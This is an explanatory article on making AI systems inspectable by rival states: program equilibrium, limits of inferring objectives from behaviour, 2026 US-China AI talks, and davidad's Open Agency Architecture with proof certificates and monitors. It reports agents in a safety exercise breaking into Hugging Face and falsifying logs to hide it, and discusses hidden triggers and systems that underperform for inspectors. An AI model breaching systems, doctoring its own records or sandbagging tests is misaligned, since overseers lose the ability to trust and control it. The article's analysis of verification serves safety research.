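# Designing AI systems that rivals can inspect, as a term of agreement between them

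## What it means to offer a rival an inspectable AI

Arms control agreements usually limit what the parties may own or do, but they could also limit how the parties build. Two states, or two competing laboratories, could agree to build their AI systems in a form the other can examine, so that an outsider can read a system's beliefs, goals and plans. A design chosen for that purpose is called a legible architecture. No known agreement between states requires one. The evidence on whether such a requirement could work comes from design proposals, experiments on readable AI, and older cases in which governments and companies opened nuclear plants, missiles or telecoms equipment (Huawei's, in Britain) to inspectors who did not trust them.

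### Why a rival cannot read a trained network

To build a modern AI system, developers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network, a very large arithmetic function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, example after example, so that the outputs score better. After training, the weights determine what the system does in every situation. Developers do not write down the system's aims or choose the weights one at a time, and no block of weights is labelled as a goal.

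A rival government with white-box access, meaning it has both the program and the weights, could run the system on any input and look at every intermediate number. But it could not read from those numbers whether the system would attack a power grid if its owner ordered it to, or if the system predicted such an order. Researchers can work out what some parts of a neural network respond to, but nobody can yet turn the weights of a large one into a list of reasons or goals, which is why these networks are usually called opaque.

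Testing helps, but inspectors can try only so many inputs, and the situations a rival worries about most (a war, a blockade, a lost connection to headquarters) are the hardest to stage. An owner acting in bad faith could also train the AI to respond in a special way to an input that inspectors would never think to try.

### Promising behaviour, decoding a network, promising a design

A state could try to reassure a rival by promising that its AI systems will not attack the rival's power grid. The promise is easy to make and reveals no secrets, but if it is false, the rival finds out only when the power goes out. If the systems are opaque, their owner may not know whether the promise is true either. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified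 logs to hide it. OpenAI could have sincerely promised beforehand that its agents would stay inside the exercise and been wrong.

The state could instead hand over the finished network for the rival's experts to decode. But the methods for decoding it do not exist yet, and handing over the weights would give the rival the system itself, which is what the two sides are competing over.

A promise about design is made before the system exists. The owner agrees to build only systems whose aims an outsider can find and read, and gives the other party a description of the system, called the declared design. The hard work then falls on the builder, who accepts the constraint and any resulting loss of performance (the legibility tax). Otherwise, an inspector would have to work out the system's aims from a mass of numbers. Someone still has to check that the owner has kept the promise.

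### The designs on offer

In one family of proposals, the parties write a world model, the part of the system that predicts what will follow from each action, in a form that people can read and argue over. They also write a specification that states precisely what the system must and must not cause. A planner then searches for a policy, a rule that gives the system's action in each situation, and delivers it with a proof certificate, a machine-checkable argument that the policy meets the specification within that world model. The policy itself may be an opaque network, since inspectors would read the world model, the specification and the certificate. If the world model is inaccurate, though, the certificate does not show that the policy will meet the specification in the real world.

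Another proposal uses one system to suggest plans, another to judge them, and a third to carry them out, while the owner records everything that passes between them. Inspectors can read that record without examining the inside of each system. The Hugging Face episode is relevant here because the record is useful only if the systems being observed cannot write to it.

The builder can instead keep a single neural network and constrain its training so that people can follow what happens inside. For example, forcing most of the weights to zero leaves each unit with few connections, which makes its role easier to trace. A related constraint is to keep the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, in ordinary readable language.

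### Four questions for any such offer

A rival that can read a system's objective, such as a score for keeping the grid stable, may still be unable to predict many of the actions a capable system would take to raise that score.

A government can publish a specification and then train a system that doesn't match it. To determine whether the system was built to the published design, an inspector needs evidence about the training itself.

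Inspectors need to know whether the system they are shown is the one the owner uses. The owner might build the declared system faithfully, show it to every visitor and use a different one. It might also keep an undeclared system in a building that no inspector visits. The evidence has to come from the computers in use, and from some way of finding any computers the owner has not declared.

An AI system's successors may not follow the design that the rivals agreed on. AI systems already help write the software for later ones, and an agreement on the design of this year's system is of little use if that system designs next year's in a form neither side can read.

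A design can do well on one of these questions and fail on the others. Nuclear safeguards and missile treaties have a long record on the second and third. They offer much less on the first, because a warhead does not have objectives, and they have no equivalent of the fourth.

### Machines that read each other's source code

The idea predates today's AI systems. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a way for two parties to cooperate by showing each other the programs that will act for them. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the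 other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one switches to any other program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The result relies on two assumptions that matter for rivals. First, the game's rules guarantee that the program shown is the program that plays, which assumes away the second and third questions above. Second, the condition compares the programs' texts letter by letter, so a single extra comma leads to defection. Writers on AI safety still took up the general idea. In 2009, Wei Dai suggested that AIs whose goals take the form of compact utility functions (scores over outcomes) might form reliable alliances by merging those functions into one.

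In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an undated essay that cites nothing later than 2020, Anni Leskelä of the Center on Long-Term Risk defines commitment ability as an agent's capacity to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. She asks which mechanisms could provide this ability between AI systems when none of them dominates. She wants a mechanism that covers many kinds of contract, depends little on any particular architecture, and is less of a burden than the cooperation is worth. None of her candidates clearly meets all three criteria.

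She calls the source-code tradition "mutually transparent architectures," and her main doubt about it comes from the history of AI. Early writers expected advanced AI to rest on an understanding of the principles of intelligence, which could have made systems elegant and readable. Progress came instead from training systems in larger and more complex environments. If that continues, she argues, advanced systems will be "hacky and opaque," as human brains are, and may be worse at reading each other than people are, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. The trend has continued so far, and the leading systems of 2026 are large trained networks.

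She allows that AI systems could become transparent again. Very capable systems might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a compact form, and might want to if transparency brought them more trade. Later systems would then be much better than early ones at making credible promises. Even so, an inspector who read every part of a rebuilt system would not know what it had set in motion before the rebuild. States face a similar problem with undeclared systems, since a perfectly legible AI in one data centre is no evidence about what is running in another.

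Leskelä's discussion of readable design in the narrower sense starts from a distinction in the interpretability literature between methods that make a model understandable by construction (few parameters, separate modules, features chosen by experts) and methods applied after training. She reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so a readable one is probably among them. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence under competition, where the amount of computation matters too. She is also sceptical of modular minds. She thinks an effective agent's reasoning is unlikely to divide into modules so cleanly that no context-dependent uncertainty remains, and that an agent could defect by using trustworthy-looking modules in underhanded ways. This is a serious objection to any scheme of separate components,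 though she supports it with an analogy to human brains and no experiment.

She also distinguishes interpreting an agent's decisions from predicting them. Someone who can interpret the decisions may still be unable to simulate or verify them in a particular negotiation, especially when the other side is smarter or hostile.

The rest of her taxonomy covers ways to make promises credible without reading the promiser's mind:

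- Several agents could jointly build a far more powerful arbitrator to check their intentions, so that none of them could secretly bias it. The cost might swallow the gains, and even a vast advantage may not be enough: as she notes, the 302-neuron wiring of a tiny worm still mostly defeated researchers.
- Trust could travel through intermediaries. If A and C each trust B, they can verify their agreements through B.
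- A simple automatic device can be transparent because it is simple, like the Soviet systems meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation. Such devices handle threats better than complicated contracts, and they go wrong when their designers have misjudged the environment.
- A principal can send a delegate with different incentives, provided that others can verify those incentives. One remedy she mentions is to train the delegate for a single negotiation while observers watch the training.
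- Reputation works while the stakes stay low. An agent that plans far ahead has reason to be honest until the one occasion that matters.

Of these, training a delegate under observation comes closest to a term that states could adopt, because outsiders can watch the training instead of having to judge a finished network. Leskelä was writing about AIs that make binding commitments to each other and says little about promises to humans, so her conclusions apply only in part. Rival governments can agree on the design before anyone builds the system, which her agents mostly cannot do. They also have to rely on human inspectors, and whatever tools those inspectors trust, to check it.

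### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk, but nothing they have published so far concerns how either side builds its systems. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were leading the dialogue, that they had already held a first session, and that another would follow before the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

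The White House and Beijing each issued their own text. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses of both, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The clauses commit the two sides to exchange views and set up a communication channel, but do not mention verification or design. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

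In a November speech, Bessent went slightly further, saying the two sides could exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, with no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*). Testing samples a model's behaviour, so even this exchange would not cover how the models are designed.

Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), gives AI one sentence, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention verification, design, or the dialogue session due that month. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi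 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fuller quotation. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work.

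The Shenzhen understanding is a promise about behaviour that is hard to check. An outside observer cannot tell whether an officer approved a strike after weighing the evidence or because a machine recommended it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits commanders could come to lean on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. A term about design would give an inspector something to look for, such as whether a person must approve every order before it passes from planner to weapon, though it would not show how carefully that person thinks.

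The politics are not promising for anything so intrusive. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. That same week, Washington tightened Chinese access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. An incident notice discloses far less than a system's objectives and plans would.

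## Why a declared objective does not settle what an AI will do

Even if the United States and China each honestly published the full objective of its military AI, neither could predict what the other's system would do, because the objective is only one of three things that produce a system's behaviour.

### Objective, beliefs and planner

Besides its objective, the system has beliefs, meaning the probabilities that its world model gives to events and to the results of each action. The planner turns the two into a policy:

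policy = planner(beliefs, objective)

This description can be useful even if a trained network does not contain three separate parts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. A person can make a fair guess about what bears will do as the climate warms without finding that belief in the bear's brain.

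Two AI systems with the same declared objective can act differently if they estimate the chance of attack differently. Suppose the objective assigns a loss of 100 to suffering the first attack, 30 to striking first, which removes the threat, and 0 to waiting in peace. Each system compares 30 with the expected loss from waiting, which is 100 times its estimate of the chance of attack. A system that estimates the chance at 0.2 has an expected loss of 20 from waiting, so it waits, while one that estimates it at 0.4 has an expected loss of 40, so it strikes. A rival who has verified the objective exactly still doesn't know whether the other system's estimate is above or below 0.3, the point where it switches to striking. The estimate also changes with every radar contact and troop train, so reading it once during an inspection would reveal little about what the system will do later. An inspector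 would need to know the rule that turns evidence into the estimate.

Two systems with the same beliefs can act just as differently if their planners differ. Suppose both put the chance of attack at 0.2 in each year. A planner that looks one year ahead waits, as before. A planner that looks two years ahead calculates a 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 chance of an attack in that period, so its expected loss from waiting is 36 and it strikes.

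Deeper search can instead lead a planner not to strike. At a belief of 0.4, a planner that compares only waiting and striking will strike. A planner that searches longer sequences might find that dispersing its forces costs 10 and cuts the chance of attack to 0.1. That plan costs 20 in total, less than either waiting or striking.

Planners also make mistakes. In a common model of error, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a planner picks an action falls exponentially with the action's loss, at a rate that can be set higher or lower. At a belief of 0.2, where waiting is the better choice, a planner strikes about 27 times in 100 if the rate is 0.1 and about once in 22,000 if it is 1.

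### The same conduct fits different beliefs and values

Decision theory has a short argument that an inspector cannot work out a system's beliefs and objective from what it does. In the argument, two agents choose between actions x and y when the world may be in either of two states.

| | Chance of state 1 | Chance of state 2 | x pays (state 1, state 2) | y pays (state 1, state 2) | Expected value of x | Expected value of y |
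|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 0 | 0, 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second agent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25, 0 | 0, 3.75 | 5 | 3 |

The two agents assign different probabilities to the states and different payoffs to the outcomes, yet they choose alike. An expected value is a sum of probabilities times payoffs, so a change in a state's probability cancels out if the payoffs in that state change in inverse proportion. The second agent's probability for state 1 is 0.4 times the first agent's, and its payoffs there are 2.5 times as large. In state 2, its probability is 1.6 times as large and its payoffs are 0.625 times as large. The same factors apply to every other action, so the expected values always match, and no choice anyone could offer the agents would distinguish them.

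The same rescaling works on the system that puts the chance of attack at 0.2. Compare it with one that puts the chance at 0.4 and assigns a loss of 50 to suffering an attack, 15 to a strike that forestalls a real attack, and 40 to a needless strike. For both systems, the expected loss is 20 from waiting and 30 from striking, so both wait. They also react alike to the same evidence, because under Bayes' rule it multiplies each system's odds of attack by the same factor. Now suppose a joint early-warning centre announces that the chance of attack is 0.35, and both systems adopt that figure. The first system's expected loss is now 35 from waiting and 30 from striking, so it strikes. The second's is 17.5 from waiting and 31.25 from striking, so it waits. A government could declare the first objective and deploy the second, and years of ordinary conduct would not expose the difference.

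Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state, which here would mean that a strike has the same value whether or not an attack was coming. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention that the standard axioms of rational choice do not imply, so the probabilities that theorists derive from a person's choices need not be that person's beliefs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane raised the same difficulty in 1990. Tsakas (2023) states that choices between actions identify beliefs only if the observer brings in an outside assumption about the agent's utility function.

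One way around this problem is to use more than the agent's actual choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also use the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities, much as the early-warning figure separated the two systems above. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that their method depends on an arbitrary choice of those probabilities and does not guarantee a unique answer, though a related set of axioms does guarantee one. For an AI, the method would mean setting the system's probabilities by hand and observing what it chooses. That requires knowing where in the system the probabilities are, which an opaque neural network does not reveal.

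### When the planner is unknown as well

So far, the planner has competently maximised expected value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's objective from their behaviour. They write the objective as a reward function, which scores each action in each state. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly. The observer then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

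Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to pick the planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. Watching the agent therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching it in more environments does not help, because the same proof applies to the policy that covers all of them.

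Occam's razor cannot exclude absurd planner–reward pairs, even though a planner that ignores its objective seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits the policy also generates it, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and a few absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One has a planner that ignores its objective and a reward of zero everywhere. Another has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

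Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward causes more trouble for an inspector. If a planner that maximises some reward fits the behaviour, a planner that minimises the opposite reward fits it equally well, and the second description is only slightly longer. A system that skilfully avoids war would act the same as one that aims at war but always chooses the actions least likely to bring it about.

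These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition. There is weaker support for Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate (an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. This shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but not that a simpler pair could explain the same behaviour. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, Occam's razor would favour it, though only by a narrow margin over its sign-reversed version.

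People judge one another's aims every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Two rival governments may not share such assumptions about each other's AI systems.

### How far stronger assumptions go

An inspector could fairly reply that nobody designed the human planner, whereas developers train an AI to score well. Assuming the system is close to optimal rules out planners that ignore or reverse their objective.

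Observing an AI's behaviour does not identify a single objective. A reward function that is constant everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A builder can also add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it when the system leaves, adjusted for the delay, without changing the best policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard theorem for agents that favour high-scoring actions but keep some randomness. It shows that their behaviour determines the reward only up to adjustments of this kind, however much data the observer has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by counting. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the 3 actions must add up to 1 in each state, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, and 10 remain free.

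*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three common models of how an agent plans (perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational, and optimal with a bonus for randomness). Under all three, the agent's behaviour leaves its objective ambiguous, but the ambiguity is harmless as long as people use the recovered objective in the environment where they observed the agent. In a new environment, that objective may lead to the wrong behaviour. The paper also finds that the inference breaks if the observer is even slightly wrong about how heavily the agent discounts the future or how the environment responds to actions. An inspector would therefore need nearly exact knowledge of a system's discount rate and its beliefs about the environment before recovering its objective.

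Varied tests can narrow down which objective an AI is pursuing. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, determines its reward up to a constant. They assume that the agent's randomness takes a known form and that the observer knows the environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why the randomness matters. If an agent always takes its best action, an observer learns which action is best but not how close the others came. Inspectors who could read the probabilities a network gives to each action would learn more than those who saw only the action it took.

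Builders face a version of the same problem with their own systems, since many fit the objective to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit such data equally well, even with unlimited data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they happened to notice and what they choose by default. A developer who declares an objective obtained this way may be declaring one of several that fit the data equally well.

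### Recovering beliefs from a known objective

If the inspector does know the objective, they can infer much more about beliefs from conduct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players, who plainly want to win the game. Given that objective and some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs can take, the researchers could infer how the players think the direction of a serve affects their chances.

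In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something similar for AI agents that can pursue many goals on request. Their algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and records which branch it pursues. Each choice shows which branch the agent is more likely to complete, and from enough choices the algorithm estimates the probabilities of what follows each action. The agent must be competent but need not satisfy any axioms of rationality. The guaranteed accuracy improves with the length of the goals the agent can handle. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of 101 steps, the estimated probability of a 50% event is off by at most about 7 percentage points. The algorithm cannot recover these probabilities from an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action.

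The guarantee is weakest for rare events. For the same agent and an event whose true chance is one in a thousand, it allows an error almost five times that chance. Rivals worry most about rare events, such as a false warning of attack. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and does its best at the goals the tester sets, but a system built to deceive inspectors might not do its best.

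Bellot and colleagues then ask what an observer can predict when the objective is known, the agent is optimal, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have watched it. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. The observer has complete data. Someone then proposes to use the system on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything the system has done so far. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

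Observing an AI's behavior can sometimes rule out particular actions in a new situation, and Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for this. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in the observed data. A war or a severed command link would be rare in that data, so an AI's conduct in peacetime would seldom rule out any action in those situations.

### What an inspector would have to see

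Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from beliefs and an objective. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective from a policy and beliefs. Their own method recovers the beliefs from a policy and an objective. Each method needs correct inputs, so an inspector can rely on a published objective only if they can confirm it by some means other than watching the system behave.

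To predict what the system will do in a crisis, an inspector therefore has to see all three parts: the objective it uses, the world model with the rule by which evidence changes its estimates, and the planner with its time horizon, search limits and error rate. The inspector can then enter the details of a blockade or a false alarm and compute the system's action, without anyone having to stage the event.

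The alternative is a proof certificate for the policy itself, showing, for example, that no situation in the world model leads the system to launch without a human order. An inspector who can check the certificate does not need to know the objective or how the planner searches, but still has to read the world model.

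## The Open Agency Architecture: a world model and specification negotiated by the parties

Rivals who want to exchange proof certificates need a world model that both accept. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed that the parties build this model together, negotiate the specification and choose a policy by bargaining. The name comes from Eric Drexler's idea of an open agency, in which separate systems propose, judge and carry out plans. Nobody has built davidad's version. He intended it for a coalition that would use powerful AI to end the period in which somebody else's AI could cause a catastrophe. The coalition's members would have conflicting interests, so much of the design would suit rival states too.

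He separates jobs that a single trained network would do all at once: learning how the world works and what people want, planning on that basis, and acting in real time. To argue that this need not reduce performance, he cites MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learned, and which he thought could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. He concedes that nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable.

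### From agenda to deployed policy

Suppose two neighbouring states, North and South, share a power line and want one AI system to control the flow of electricity across it. An agenda-setting system first helps their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. North might discuss prices and emergency supply, but not the power its air bases draw.

AI services that davidad calls modellers then draft the world model. They fit formal models to data and combine them into a description of the grid, the weather and the demand for electricity, which experts from both sides review much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers look for possible errors by generating scenarios that the current model allows but that would surprise an expert, such as a line whose capacity rises as it heats up. A version-control system records every change, who has reviewed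 it, where one party defers to the other and where they have agreed to disagree.

Other services, called elicitors, help people state what they want in the formal language of the model. Some of them search for outcomes that people would hate even though they satisfy every preference stated so far, such as a power grid kept reliable by disconnecting every factory. The preferences have their own version control because a change to the model can change what a preference means.

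A reinforcement-learning system next searches for policies that do well inside the model under many weightings of the preferences. A verified simulator looks for the worst outcome the model allows under each policy. It uses branch and bound, a method that splits the possible situations into groups, calculates a guaranteed limit on the harm in each, and splits again wherever the limit is too loose. davidad is willing to let clever but untrusted AI suggest where to split, because a poor suggestion wastes time but cannot make a limit false.

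A bargaining solver then works out what each party would get from each policy and picks one. The representatives receive a report comparing that policy with doing nothing, and decide whether to deploy it. davidad suggests deciding by a weighted majority vote, or by some method that a weighted majority prefers. Two rival states would presumably each insist on a veto.

The deployed policy makes only high-level decisions and leaves detailed jobs, such as opening a particular switch, to narrower policies that run for short periods. It combines many separate estimates of the state of the world so that tampering with a few has little effect. It also has an expiry date, perhaps decades away, to limit how long today's choices bind people while researchers work on something better. When it expired, the parties would have to negotiate again over its replacement.

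### Ranges of probability instead of single numbers

North's engineers might put the chance that the line fails on a winter day at 1%, and South's at 5%. An ordinary model needs one figure, but davidad uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. Here the set contains every value from 1% to 5%, and a planner judges each option by whichever value is worst for that option.

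Suppose a blackout costs 100. At full load, a line failure always causes one. At reduced load, it causes one only a tenth of the time, but the lost trade costs 3 a day. The expected daily loss depends on the chance of failure:

| | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reduced load | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

A planner that uses the midpoint of the range, 3%, runs the line at full load, while one that uses the worst value, 5%, reduces the load because 5% exceeds 3.5%.

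Specifications work the same way. If the two states agree that the chance of a blackout must not exceed 1% on any day, the certificate has to prove that this holds for every value in the range. Reduced load passes because its highest risk is a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%. Full load fails, although it would have passed on North's figure. The governments only had to accept a range that included both figures, without settling whose engineers were right.

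Wide ranges can rule out useful policies. If this one ran up to 20%, the chance of a blackout at reduced load could reach 2%, and the only policy left might be to disconnect the line. A commenter who summarised the plan under davidad's post thought its main hope was that the set could be broad enough for some member to expose whatever a hostile AI hoped to slip past the parties, but narrow enough for useful policies to pass. The commenter thought a toy example should be able to show this, and reported that davidad agreed and had one on his list.

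### A bargain over three policies

Suppose the search returns three policies that all meet the blackout limit. An export-first policy uses the line mainly to sell North's surplus, a reserve-first policy keeps most of the line's capacity free for South's emergencies, and a shared policy does some of each. Each state scores the three policies and the option of having no agreement.

The solver picks the policy with the largest Nash product, which is the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no agreement.

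| | North's score | South's score | North's gain | South's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Export-first | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Shared | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Reserve-first | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The shared policy wins. Adding the scores would have favoured export-first, with 14 against 12 and 9, but a ranking by sums depends on the units each side uses. If South multiplied all its scores by ten, the sums would favour reserve-first, while every product would grow tenfold and their ranking would stay the same.

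Sometimes a lottery does better than any single policy. Without the shared policy, the best product a single policy could achieve would be 10. A draw that gives export-first a 57% chance and reserve-first the rest yields expected gains of about 6.1 and 2.7, and a product of nearly 17. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, describe this method of optimising over lotteries in a 2023 roadmap. The original proposal takes its random numbers from a public source, so each side could confirm that nobody had rigged the draw.

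The parties can easily check the solver but not its inputs. If North claimed that it could build a grid controller alone and would therefore score 7 without an agreement, the product would be 5 for the export-first policy and 3 for the shared policy, so export-first would win. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone. Turan and colleagues mention two-party code by davidad that avoids this question by using a "random dictator" as the fallback, which gives each party an equal chance of getting its favourite policy. A state that thinks it is stronger might not accept that fallback.

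### The four hypotheses

davidad rests the plan on four hypotheses. He doesn't list tests for them, but each has consequences that could fail.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough for the task | Observations keep falling outside the model's ranges, or the ranges have to be so wide that no useful policy passes |
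| Deontic sufficiency | People can write a list of warning features such that keeping them all near zero makes catastrophe very unlikely, and a policy can do so | Someone finds a catastrophe in which every feature stays near zero, or no policy can keep them there |
| Model-checking feasibility | Developers can train policies whose safety a verified checker can establish, soon enough that they would gain by switching | Proofs for useful policies cost too much, or provable policies perform far worse than ordinary ones |
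| Time-bounded optimisation | Developers can train strong agents with a deadline that do not lock in outcomes beyond it | Agents trained this way still secure resources or control for use after the deadline |

He is most confident of the last. He is optimistic about the warning features because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on mathematically defining boundaries that others should not cross, such as the one around a person or a community.

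He also expects that if any hypothesis fails, people will notice before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for model checking, since everyone can see when a proof is missing. It is less convincing for the world model, because a model can match every observation and still be wrong about something nobody has tried, as in the example of the medical AI and the second drug.

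### What a rival could check

By the end, each government holds the certificate, along with the world model and specification that its own experts have argued over. The certificate may be too long for anyone to read, but a small program can check it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. It compares checking a certificate to confirming that an object is a needle, which is much easier than finding one in a haystack. North and South could each write a checker and run it at home. Neither would have to trust the AI that found the policy or the proof, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

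Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for the policy to be readable too, because a readable world model may be much easier to build than a readable policy that performs well, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models and verifiers by how much safety each would provide, and the rankings help to show what a rival should accept. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom of the world models, and a rival could not audit one. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher. Some verifiers give an estimate that is guaranteed to become correct only if the computer runs forever, which is of little use to an inspector who has to report by a certain date. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation would be much more useful.

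In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) calls for common software through which several actors can "verify certificates from each other's AI systems" against internationally agreed norms. Dalrymple and colleagues support the idea by noting that states ratified some nuclear treaties largely because each could verify what the others were doing. The comparison holds only partly, because certificates do not reveal undeclared systems.

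Even a declared system is hard to verify, because a rival would ordinarily need the network to check a proof about it, and the owner will not want to hand over the weights. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which has the same title as Dalrymple's document, Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs. These establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but she thinks adapting them to this scale needs more research. She adds that the other party needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question.

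### What the proof leaves open

Suppose the line's real chance of failing on a winter day is 12%, which falls outside the agreed range because both sides' engineers relied on old weather records. The certificate for reduced load is still valid, but the real chance of a blackout is 1.2%, which is over the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 99.8% for a day and 42% for a year. Short certificates that the parties renew often are therefore more useful than long ones. But the parties can't prove the value of ε. They have to estimate it from experience, and they have the least experience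 with crises.

The model can also leave something out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the systems' hardware. People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would list the things a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and require the proof to hold for all of them. This suits rivals well, since neither needs to accept the other's account of its intentions, but the proof doesn't cover a move that nobody listed.

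A party could also plant an error in the model. South might supply maintenance records that make its substations look sturdier than they are. AI services could check the model for inconsistencies, but if only South has the records, the error may go unnoticed. Ammann writes that as machines take over writing proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

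Dalrymple and colleagues propose that, after deployment, monitors compare incoming data with the world model and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Switching the system off is often unsafe, for example when it runs a power grid or drives a car in traffic. The backup would also need a certificate that both sides accept.

### Objections and davidad's replies

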